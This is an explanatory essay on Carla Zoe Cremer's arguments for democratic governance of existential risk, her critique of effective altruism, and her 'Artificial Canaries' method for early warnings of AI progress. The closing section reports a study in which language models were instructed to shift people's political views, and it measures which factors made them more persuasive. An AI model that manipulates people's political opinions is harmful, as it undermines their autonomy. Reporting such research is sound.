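# Carla Zoe Cremer's case for democratic and anticipatory governance of AI and existential risk

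## Carla Zoe Cremer's work and the approach it criticises

Carla Zoe Cremer researches artificial intelligence, cognitive science and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. She argues, mostly with co-authors, that small circles of experts and funders should not decide for everyone which of these risks are acceptable. She criticises expert-led (or technocratic) governance, in which specialists, companies and officials make that decision with little or no direct public involvement. One alternative she favours is the citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

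### From member to critic

Cremer built her career inside the institutions she criticises. CERN's *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, a biography from before autumn 2021, lists her as a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, and as an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. She was about to start a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Oxford on a scholarship from Bostrom's institute. The institute was therefore funding her studies when she published her main critique of Bostrom's ideas.

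Cremer came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement started by Oxford philosophers around 2009. Its members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. They began with global poverty, and many have since turned to AI and other threats to humanity's long-run future.

Kinstler (2022), in *The good delusion*, an article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes how Cremer joined the effective altruism movement. She grew up on a farm near Marburg, heard of the movement from a friend at Oxford, pledged a tenth of her income to good causes and became one of the movement's public faces in Germany. In 2018 she interviewed at Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who later became one of the movement's largest donors, but she returned to her studies instead. Kinstler writes that by July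 2020 Cremer had stopped calling herself an effective altruist. In her own Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer admits to a brief love affair with the movement but says she always refused the label. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, although she could have spoken for the movement while disliking its name.

Cremer liked the research field at first. In an early, undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Carla Zoe Cremer*, she praised it as a place where "everyone welcomes your initiative".

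Her public criticism began in July 2020 with a post on the movement's online forum. She attacked "value-alignment", a term effective altruists often used for people who shared their outlook. As far as she could find, none of their organisations had concisely defined it. She granted that preferring value-aligned people makes sense in the short run. People who agree waste no time arguing over methods, so a movement that wants the most impact per dollar will hire and fund them. But nobody yet knows what does the most good over the long run. The movement therefore depends on noticing its own mistakes, and people who think alike tend to miss the same ones.

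Cremer thought the problem reinforced itself. A few leaders, who are similar to begin with and move between the same organisations, choose whom to fund and hire. Members value intelligence and assume the leaders have more of it, so someone who finds a leader's view odd wonders whether they have failed to understand it, and keeps quiet. People who feel out of place leave or never join, which makes the group even more uniform.

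Her best numbers were on ethics. In surveys between 2014 and 2019, between 64% and 81% of effective altruists leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories on which only outcomes make an act right or wrong, compared with about 23% of philosophers. Cremer allowed that consequentialism might be correct and that effective altruists might be better at seeing it. She acknowledged that much of her other evidence was five years of personal experience. The surveys show that effective altruists agree on ethics to an unusual degree, but not that their decisions suffered as a result. Cremer did not claim to know how much agreement is useful, and asked for research into the question. Later critics made a similar complaint. *What actually is “value-alignment”?* says that members typically use the term to mean commitment to a particular package of views, and not just to the goal of doing the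 most good.

Two papers on AI followed in 2021. For *Deep Limitations?*, which she wrote alone, Cremer interviewed experts about the limits of deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. In *Artificial Canaries*, she and the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to identify early warning signs of major AI progress.

Cremer's main work on existential risk, *Democratising Risk*, came out as a preprint in December 2021. She and Luke Kemp, a catastrophic-risk researcher at Cambridge, contributed equally to it. Kinstler reports that more than 20 people read drafts of the paper and that it went through 28 revisions. Cremer recalls that some effective altruists urged the pair not to publish because they feared the paper would cost their institutions vital donations. The 2024 reprint in *An Anthology of Global Risk* adds a summary but leaves the argument unchanged.

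Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. Two months later, Cremer argued in the Vox essay that institutions, not individuals' good intentions, have to keep risk-taking in check. In a post on the movement's forum after the collapse, under the name CarlaZoeC, she mentioned that she still did not spend her time on "your forum". She seems to have made no public statement on these questions in 2025 or 2026, so her published positions predate the AI systems now in use.

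Cremer's work repeatedly asks who is entitled to decide which risks are worth taking, and with what knowledge. In 2020 she worried that a uniform group cannot see its own errors. Her AI papers deal with what experts do and don't know about where the technology is going, and with how the wider public could learn of major changes in time to debate them. With Kemp, she asked "who gets to put forward recommendations and who gets to choose between them". Their case starts with the founding texts of existential risk research, which they think define existential risk in a way that includes an unusual set of values without saying so.

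### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning. In 2002 he applied the term to risks that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of that life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In the 2013 paper, humanity fulfils its potential by reaching "technological maturity", roughly the highest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible, and then making good use of it. An existential catastrophe can happen in four ways: humans die out before maturity, they never reach it because civilisation collapses or stagnates, they reach it in an irredeemably flawed form, or they reach it and then ruin their prospects.

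The definition covers intelligent life originating on Earth, not *Homo sapiens* specifically. Humans giving way to more capable successors would not necessarily count as a loss. Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk more openly, as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He postpones the question of what that potential is, arguing that humanity should first minimise the risks and then take its time over a "Long Reflection" about what kind of future it wants.

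Cremer and Kemp think this order cannot work, because nobody can identify threats to the potential without knowing roughly what it is. They concede that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and that quite different moral theories can explain why extinction would be bad. Ord's defenders could add that the plan is only to keep options open, but they would still need to say which options. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might ask why. Cremer and Kemp have the stronger argument here, since these contested cases are exactly where a definition is needed. They also point out that none of the standard definitions specifies how much potential has to be lost, or how permanently, before a risk qualifies.

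They propose studying what might cause a global catastrophe or human extinction separately from the ethical questions of what makes extinction bad and which kinds of society are worth wanting. Scientists can study the causes without first agreeing on the ideal future, while the ethical questions call for different skills and procedures.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the outlook behind these definitions the techno-utopian approach (TUA) and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable to explore ways of being beyond the human, whether as modified people, cyborgs or simulated minds. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise total well-being, so an extra happy life counts as a gain no matter who lives it or when. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations we may be obliged to choose whatever we expect to have the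 best effect on the very long-term future.

Together, these beliefs lead to enormous estimates of the number of future lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-end estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth, and Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives if our descendants spread through space and turn matter into computers. For anyone who accepts the second figure and adds up well-being as a total utilitarian does, even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing that future outweighs almost anything we could do for people alive today.

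If people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom's definition would class that future as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone soon. Cremer and Kemp consider this the most telling consequence of the definition, and they suspect most people would find it hard to accept.

They read the definition correctly, with one qualification, because the stagnation has to be permanent and a very long plateau that eventually ended would not count. Their claim that the approach treats the two outcomes as morally equivalent goes further than the definition does, since two events can both be catastrophes without being equally bad. Still, a total utilitarian would come close to treating them as equivalent, because 10¹⁶ lives are only about one part in 10⁴² of 10⁵⁸. Measured against that maximum, a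 long and contented life on Earth is barely distinguishable from extinction. Ord's looser wording does not clearly avoid the problem either, since he lists a world that completely renounces further technological progress among his "desired dystopias".

To show that these beliefs are rare, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism. Total utilitarians are a subset of a subset of that group. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all three major theories are minority views among philosophers. Cremer's own 2020 post cited a survey of philosophers that put deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) at 25% and virtue ethics at 18%. Surveys of philosophers also don't measure what the public believes.

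For transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, with 760 responses, in which 90% of respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. They acknowledge that a survey of the association's members cannot show how many people outside it would accept the ideas. For longtermism they have no headcount, only studies in which ordinary people's views about future lives shift with context and with the wording of the question. Their conclusion that the whole package is "likely a rare view" is therefore only a reasonable guess. They say that rarity does not make a belief false, but they worry about a field that relies on one uncommon outlook when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

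### Is the description fair?

One could reply that people can worry about existential risk without holding any of the three beliefs, because the death of everyone now alive is reason enough. Ord himself appeals to obligations between generations and to the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp accept that such reasons support concern about extinction, but deny that they support strong longtermism.

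They respond to the further complaint that few researchers accept every part of the TUA by calling it an "ideal type", a simplified model that real cases match to varying degrees. People speak of capitalism, for example, although no two capitalist countries are alike. They add that the most widely read texts share much of the model, and that each criticism applies only to the texts that rely on the belief in question. As evidence of the TUA's influence, they note that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them in May 2021, while one of the few alternative frameworks had 24.

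This works well for Bostrom's early papers, which state all three beliefs, but less well for the people around him. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote a 2019 working paper on strong longtermism, yet MacAskill told Kinstler that he was "much less sure" of the strong version than of the claim that the long-run future should be one priority among others. Greaves gives her own money to global health charities. Views vary even more in the wider movement. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, a member's defence of the movement, Olvera (2026) credits it with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries, and says that many members, even in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill us all.

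The ideal type also weakens the argument from rarity. The more beliefs it includes, the easier it is to show that hardly anyone in the general population holds all of them, but the same is then likely to be true of existential risk researchers. Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the definitions is stronger, because other researchers use those definitions whether or not they share Bostrom's ethics. The two camps are also sometimes closer than the label suggests. MacAskill, for example, has proposed permanent citizens' assemblies to represent the interests of future generations.

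## Why she wants the public to decide which risks to take

Cremer and Kemp propose that policies for reducing existential risk should go through deliberative assemblies and then require approval from ordinary citizens. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they understand democracy as rule by many people who think differently from one another, hold equal power, and deliberate before they vote. Procedures can meet this standard to different degrees. Cremer and Kemp defend their proposal with arguments about values, the accuracy of group judgement, and the harm that safety measures can do.

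### Values

The argument from values runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can rank existential risks, or choose between ways of reducing them, without some view of which futures are good.
2. People disagree about which futures are good, and nobody knows which moral theory is right.
3. Everyone bears the risks, whatever moral theory the decision-makers hold.
4. So a wide public should decide which risks to take, and not a small group with one outlook.

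Ord tries to get round the first premise with his Long Reflection, in which humanity makes itself safe now and debates its ideal future later. Cremer and Kemp object that it is hard to recognise threats to an undefined potential, and that making humanity safe already involves choosing between futures. A transhumanist would see slowing technology down as a loss, while someone else may see speeding it up as the danger. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet he recommends research into making advanced AI safe and does not recommend delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. By the time people debated whether they wanted the technology, they would already have it.

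The best objection to having the public decide is that nearly everyone agrees extinction is bad, so experts could work on preventing it without consulting the public first, and leave other questions for later. Cremer and Kemp concede much of this. They accept that an asteroid strike would destroy good options on almost any view, and that some researchers may prefer to study only extinction. But they ask the field to separate risks that look bad under a broad range of values from those that look bad only under one idea of human potential.

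But people who agree that extinction is bad can still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and not because billions of people would never be born. She and Bostrom could both vote to deflect the asteroid, but they would probably disagree about how much people alive today should sacrifice for a tiny reduction in a remote risk. Agreeing that extinction is bad doesn't settle how much experts may sacrifice to prevent it, and most policy disputes are about that. So Cremer and Kemp's first premise withstands the objection in almost all but the easiest cases.

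Philosophers can also handle moral disagreement without asking the public, for example by weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and picking the option with the best weighted score. Cremer and Kemp reply that the theories may not share a common scale, and that total utilitarianism tends to outweigh the others once the calculation includes enormous future populations. A vote avoids the second problem because each voter counts once, however much value their preferred theory assigns to an outcome.

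Voting also leaves out future generations, as a commenter on Cremer and Kemp's forum post about the paper pointed out. If bearing a risk entitles people to a say in it, people born in 2150 are entitled to one too, and the third premise doesn't justify leaving every decision to people alive now. An assembly could appoint members to speak for future generations, but someone would still have to guess what those generations want.

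### Accuracy

Even if everyone agreed on the goal, they would still have to work out which dangers are real and which policies help. Cremer and Kemp claim that diverse groups do this better. They rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page for the premise that a diverse group can outperform a more able but more uniform one, and on Landemore for the premise that including more people is a good way to get diversity. They conclude that democracies should make fewer mistakes in the long run than any small group of wise people.

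Guessing a number is the simplest case. Say the true value is 30 and three people guess:

| Guesses | Average individual miss | Group average | Group's miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 60 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 10, 12, 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| 10, 20, 90 | 30 | 40 | 10 |

The people in the second row guess slightly better than those in the first, but they all err in the same direction, so averaging barely helps them. In the first row the errors cancel exactly. In general, the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. That is 467 − 467 = 0 for the first row and 327 − 3 = 324, or 18², for the second.

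The identity does not imply that more diversity means less error, because changing the diversity usually changes the individual errors too. The variance in the third row is nearly three times that in the first, yet the group does worse, because the new guess differs from the others mainly by being wrong. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises Landemore for claiming that an extra unit of diversity reduces the group's error by as much as an extra unit of ability.

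Hong and Page's own result is about searching for solutions. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they simulated a circle of 2,000 possible answers, each with a random value. Each problem solver was a list of three step lengths, such as 12, 4 and 13. It checked the answer that many places ahead, moved there if it was better, and stopped when none of its steps helped. In a team, each solver started where the last one got stuck. A team of ten solvers picked at random beat a team of the ten that had scored best alone. Hong and Page attribute this to the best solvers being similar and so getting stuck in the same places.

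They also proved a theorem. It assumes that:

- all solvers rank the answers in the same way, and none ever makes an answer worse;
- every solver sometimes fails to find the best answer;
- whenever the group has not yet found the best answer, at least one available solver can improve on the current one;
- a single solver is best on average, and any number of copies of it do no better than one.

An example adapted from Romaniega shows how this works. Four answers, A to D, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Ann can improve A to B and C to D, but cannot improve B. Ben can only improve B to C. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann scores 0.75 and Ben 0.69, so Ann is more able. But if they start from A, a hundred people with Ann's abilities would stop at B, while Ann and Ben together would reach D.

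The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that these assumptions already contain the conclusion. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. A "random" team picked by fifty rolls almost certainly includes all six. A "best" team, picked by rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty, is fifty copies of one solver. So the theorem compares all six solvers with one of them, after assuming that the six together always succeed and the one doesn't. Fifty real people, unlike these copies, would divide up the work. Thompson also reran the simulation and found that teams with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the typical random team, which suggests that the random teams did well because of randomness rather than diversity.

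Her criticism of the theorem seems right. The simulation has held up better, since it works without meeting the theorem's strict conditions. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated a version of it with teams of nine, and the random team won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But a solver that did well on one random set of answers usually did badly on the next, so they doubt that "ability" is the right word for what the best team had; "luck" would be closer. When they made the problems smoother, so that nearby answers had similar values and skill carried over from one problem to another, the best performers won. The random teams won again when there was a larger stock of methods to draw on. Mixed teams of experts and non-experts did particularly well when all members searched at the same time.

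Evidence from people is just as mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes an earlier experiment in which diversity beat ability when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they tackled an abstract statistical problem. Reijula and Kuorikoski analysed Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

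Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, argues that including more people makes a group smarter, other things being equal and on some reasonable assumptions. Since nobody knows which problems a society will face, nobody knows whose way of thinking it will need, and including everyone (or a random sample) is the easiest way to avoid leaving it out. Romaniega replies that the same uncertainty is a reason to include everyone above some threshold of competence, which would support giving more power to the knowledgeable. He doesn't endorse that conclusion on the basis of these theorems, and he accepts that diversity matters, but he argues that the mathematics does not favour democracy over its rivals.

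Cremer and Kemp therefore overstate their case when they write that accuracy gains from diversity trump gains from individual accuracy. Hong and Page's result is also in tension with their argument from values, because it assumes solvers who all agree on what counts as a better answer, and Cremer and Kemp say people do not agree on this when they think about the future. At most, the result could help with factual questions. It gives decent support to Cremer and Kemp's more modest request for a wider range of researchers, but much less to the claim that a public assembly will out-think a panel of specialists.

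Forecasts of AI progress offer a rough check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, for example, but the companies passed that by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Experts also made some very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds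 of other important open problems.

Almost everyone made these errors in the same direction, so polling more people would not have helped much. Crowds of forecasters do not always fail like this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in one survey the median forecast for the year-end score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

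None of this tests deliberation, because people typically answer a forecasting survey alone, without questioning witnesses or defending their guess to someone who disagrees, and Landemore's argument depends on people correcting one another. Members of an assembly could hear from the AI experts and adopt their better forecasts. They would also have to say what people should accept, which is a different question from what will happen. Todd's company leaders came closest on timing, but being right about when a technology will arrive doesn't give anyone the authority to impose its risks on others. His results do suggest that an assembly relying on first impressions would probably plan for slower progress than it is going to get.

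### Limiting harm

Measures against one danger can create another. Cremer and Kemp call this response risk, a concept they take from climate research. They argue that the fear of extinction could justify almost any measure, and that citizens are likely to reject measures that would hurt them. If so, public control works as a fail-safe against harmful measures even when the public is no better than experts at spotting dangers.

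Cremer and Kemp worry most about what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to reassert and extend their power. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act allowed the authorities to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecution, and its provisions underpinned much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Cremer and Kemp's closest precedent for an existential threat is nuclear weapons. Because war might come suddenly, the US gave the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. It also built an unprecedented system of military secrecy, which in their view did little demonstrable good in stopping the spread of the weapons but weakened public control over the people who held them.

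Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is their example from inside the field. He imagines inventions that would by default destroy civilisation, such as a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make. He suggests that preventing this might take real-time surveillance of everyone. People would wear "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, and "freedom officers" could send drones or police to intervene.

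Defenders can say that Bostrom was exploring what a hypothetical world would require. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published the essay in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and publicised it in a TED talk and a magazine article. One of those implications was that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the dangerous invention. That goes beyond a thought experiment, although the recommendation is conditional. Their worry doesn't depend on Bostrom having bad intentions, because an aspiring autocrat could use his argument and ignore the conditions.

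A harder problem is that some of Cremer and Kemp's own examples come from democracies. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, and the United States was a democracy when it built its nuclear secrecy. Cremer and Kemp could reply that officials made the nuclear decisions largely out of public view. They cite disaster research finding that mass panic is a myth but elite panic is real, and surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. This reply is reasonable, but it means that elections are not enough of a fail-safe, and most of their historical evidence is about countries with elections.

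That evidence is uneven:

- **Famine.** Cremer and Kemp write that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition. The usual explanation is that a government facing voters and a free press cannot afford to ignore mass starvation. The exception matters here, because malnutrition is slower and easier to overlook. Voters can punish a government for a visible disaster they lived through, and nobody gets to do that after an extinction.
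- **War.** They write that democracies make war less likely. The well-established finding is narrower: democracies rarely fight each other. Whether they fight less overall is much more disputed, and they have often fought non-democracies.
- **Disaster deaths.** They cite a study in which more people died in natural disasters where the executive used more emergency provisions, controlling for the disaster's size and severity. This is a correlation. Countries with weak administrations may lean on emergency powers and also be bad at rescuing people.

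They also mention complaints that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, and take these as a sign that the public does care about catastrophes. That is a reasonable inference, but caution has response risks too. A public that rejects nuclear power and burns more coal makes climate change worse. The fail-safe argument is more convincing as a case for giving citizens a veto over drastic measures such as mass surveillance, where they can see what they stand to lose, than as a case for letting them design the whole response.

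### What they ask for

Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly, as well as to separate risk science from ethics. They want the field to learn from climate science and disaster research, which study how exposed and vulnerable people are as well as the hazard itself. They say analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels, and they want researchers from more countries, classes, disciplines and ideologies. Finally, they want policy proposals to go to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider pool of citizens.

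The last request is the most radical and the least worked out. Cremer and Kemp don't say who would convene the assemblies, which countries' citizens would sit in them, or what should happen when two assemblies disagree. They also don't explain how ordinary people could review a policy whose details would help someone build a weapon. Some early readers complained that the 28-page paper tried to do too much at once and asserted more than it argued. One was annoyed that it dismissed differential technological development, the plan to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, without giving the case for it. Cremer and Kemp had asked why such fine-tuning should be easier than a simple ban. It's a good question, but a worldwide ban would need inspectors and enforcement, which carry their own response risks.

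### Reforms for effective altruism

When Cremer and Kemp released the paper, Cremer published a forum post that applied the same thinking to effective altruism itself. She asked the movement to:

- protect whistleblowers and pay for critical work;
- make funding decisions and the private leaders' forum transparent;
- break up its big funding bodies and rely less on technology billionaires;
- give people lower down some control over how funders distribute money;
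- stop glorifying individual thought-leaders and stop treating everything as too dangerous to discuss.

She wrote that the pair had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. The warnings about lost donations had often come privately from senior scholars, and Cremer said she did not know whether the fear was justified. Others thanked them in private but would not do so publicly. Several funders replied under the post. MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to help fund critics. A commenter from Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, said that whoever had issued the warnings did not speak for it. The head of another fund also invited critical work. These replies are to the funders' credit, but they don't show that the problem was imaginary, because people who keep quiet for fear of losing a grant never find out whether they would have lost it.

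Cremer wrote in that post that "good intentions just only get you so far". FTX collapsed eleven months later, and her Vox essay made the same point about Bankman-Fried. The collapse supports her general argument for institutional checks better than it supports each item on her list. Whistleblower protection at a charity would probably not have uncovered fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange, but relying less on one billionaire would have left fewer organisations without funding when his money disappeared.

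The main objection to giving the community control over grants is that the money isn't the community's. Donors are entitled to spend it as they like, and they might stop giving if they lose control. In the discussion under Cremer's post, one commenter asked why an animal-rights funder should not prefer applicants who care about animals. Another distinguished between choosing a topic, which any funder may do, and rewarding researchers for reaching the funder's conclusions, which spoils the research.

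Cremer's strongest answer is that this money is unusual because it pays for most of a field that advises governments on risks everyone bears, and owning the money does not entitle a donor to decide how to handle those risks for other people. That is a good argument for publishing funding decisions and protecting whistleblowers, which take no money from donors, but a poor one for letting effective altruists vote on grants. By Cremer's own account they are an unusually like-minded group, so their votes would spread power within the movement without bringing in the public, as she wants to do.

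## Early warning signs as prompts for public debate

If the public is to decide which risks to take, it has to hear about them in time to debate them. Cremer's two AI papers from 2021 address this problem, and the second builds on the first.

### Reasons instead of dates

For *Deep Limitations?*, Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and most of the others were philosophers, mathematicians, psychologists or neuroscientists. She asked what was stopping deep learning from producing high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. One of her questions was why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper.

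Earlier researchers had mostly asked experts when advanced AI would arrive. Katja Grace and colleagues, for example, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers implied a 50% chance of such AI within 45 years of 2016. But some respondents were confident that it would arrive within a decade, and others saw only a 10% chance by the end of the century. Cremer thought that people cannot tell from such numbers which experts to believe, why they disagree or what would change their minds. Most AI researchers also have no training in forecasting.

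Her interviewees named 40 limitations of deep learning, including weak grammar, poor causal reasoning and a lack of common sense. Cremer then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both cited in support of opposite conclusions, and found five:

- whether neural networks form abstract concepts;
- whether their success on new test data shows that they generalise well;
- whether they can build compact models of cause and effect, and whether they need to;
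- whether long-term planning will emerge by itself in complex enough training environments;
- whether AI has to learn by intervening in the real world.

Optimists stressed how much progress had come from adding data and computing power, and thought that more of both might produce new skills such as reasoning. Pessimists thought that essential insights were still missing. Cremer did not take a side. Her sample was small and, as she acknowledged, leaned heavily towards white men. The study also soon became outdated, because she finished the interviews before OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and language models quickly overcame several of the limitations her interviewees had named, most obviously grammar. Still, later readers can check the interviewees' reasons one by one, which they could not do with a list of predicted dates.

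### How the method works

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to turn this kind of expert knowledge into early warnings. Miners used to take canaries underground because bad air harmed the birds first. A canary in AI is a milestone that unlocks many others, or blocks the way to an important one. The method has four steps:

1. Choose an event to watch for, such as a research breakthrough or the automation of a type of job.
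2. Ask experts from different fields about the milestones on the way to it. Each question should fit the person. Machine learning researchers know the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists know which human abilities machines lack, but neither group is expert on the whole route to HLMI. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone.
3. Have the experts draw a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts can draw separate graphs and merge them, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.
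4. Look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

The second step relies on the claim that diverse groups judge better, so it inherits the doubts about that claim.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on HLMI, using 34 milestones from Cremer's interviews. Part of their graph concerns flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and then retrieve and update it in new situations. They explain each of its arrows:

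| Arrow | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Compact representations → flexible memory | Raw input is too bulky to store, so a system has to compress it first. |
| Flexible memory → reinterpreting old data | To revise what it knows, a system has to retrieve and alter what it stored. |
| Flexible memory → learning from changing data | It has to correct earlier data as new data comes in. |
| Flexible memory → continual learning | It has to do the same over long periods. |
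| Flexible memory → coping with irregular environments and late rewards | It has to remember which past actions paid off. |
| Flexible memory → reasoning by analogy | It has to recall earlier cases to compare them with a new one. |

Flexible memory became a candidate canary because it had five arrows leading out. Another candidate was a type of representation that allows variable binding, which means attaching symbols to what a system has learned so that it can reuse them. Someone who understands "x + 2", for instance, can put any number in place of x. Cremer and Whittlestone thought this ability underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Their last candidate was positing unobservables, which means inferring things nobody can see directly, such as people's intentions. They thought it would depend on abstract concepts and help with causal reasoning.

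Cremer and Whittlestone say they drew this map on their own, and no expert group has validated it. This is a serious gap because they expected the method's value to come from experts arguing with one another.

### From warning to debate

Cremer and Whittlestone want canaries to prompt participatory technology assessments. A participatory technology assessment is any structured process in which citizens help to judge a technology and how society should use it, such as a citizen jury or a deliberative poll. Organisers would consult the people the technology is most likely to affect, and the canary would give them something specific to discuss. Governments, research groups and AI companies could all run these assessments. Regulators could also use canaries without such an assessment, for example to decide which research to monitor.

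Cremer and Whittlestone would wait for a canary, or early warning sign, before asking citizens to deliberate, because citizens cannot debate every new result and money for deliberation is limited. Developers also know much more than citizens about what is coming, so experts would pick out the developments that deserve attention and citizens would debate what to do about them. This leaves experts with a lot of power over the agenda. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that someone has to choose which event to watch for before the method can start, and suggest that citizens could help to choose it.

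They also warn that some consultations only legitimise a technology its backers have already chosen. They do not explain how to prevent this, and they say that giving such assessments influence in representative democracies is an unsolved problem.

Cremer and Whittlestone's example of success is vTaiwan, a consultation process that Taiwanese civic technologists and officials started in 2014. Participants post short statements online and vote on each other's, and software finds the statements that otherwise opposed groups agree on. Its best-known case, in 2015, was about how to regulate Uber. This is decent evidence that citizens can work through complicated technology policy. But Uber had been operating in Taipei since 2013, so participants were judging a service they could already use. Cremer and Whittlestone are asking people to judge technologies that do not exist yet, which is harder,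 and vTaiwan provides little evidence about whether they can. The Taiwanese government could also ignore the results.

### Did progress follow the map?

AI now proves major open theorems. Cremer and Whittlestone's map places mathematical reasoning after variable binding, so someone monitoring the map should have seen a breakthrough in variable binding first.

It is hard to say whether progress took that route. Companies mostly trained larger neural networks on more data, and then trained them to reason at length. They did not first solve variable binding as a separate research problem. The networks may have learned it along the way, in which case the arrow is correct, or they may do mathematics without anything that should be called variable binding. Either way, the canary gave no usable warning, because Cremer and Whittlestone never specified a test for when AI had reached it. Flexible memory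 has the same problem. AI agents can now write notes to themselves and reread them during long tasks, and people could argue indefinitely about whether that counts as flexible memory.

The second step of the method may be partly to blame. It turns every limitation into a milestone, which fits the view of the pessimists among Cremer's interviewees, who expected researchers to need new ideas to overcome obstacles. The optimists thought that scaling up might remove many obstacles at once, and that some obstacles did not matter. Yet none of the 34 milestones is "more computing power". The closest is "scalability", which Cremer and Whittlestone define as coping with new features without disproportionately more data or computing power. If a single cause drives many milestones, they tend to arrive close together, and the early ones give little warning of the later ones. So far the optimists look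 closer to the truth. A real panel might have spotted the omission, since several of Cremer's interviewees already held the optimists' view.

### Chatbots and voters

Cremer and Whittlestone's other illustration has held up better. They asked what technical progress would make it cheaper or easier to manipulate elections with algorithms. They would begin by interviewing people who do this, such as online campaign managers and government organisations that run fake accounts. They assumed, for the example, that the main bottleneck would be bots' poor language skills, because people often leave a chat when they realise they are talking to a machine. Experts in language technology, developmental linguistics and evolutionary biology would then map the milestones. One possible canary was sentiment analysis, software that detects opinion or emotion in a text.

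Chatbots have since become fluent, and researchers have measured how well they persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after chatting with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

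The largest gains did not come from where many people expected:

- Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect.
- Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training (the tuning that follows the main training) were 3.5 points apart.
- Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.
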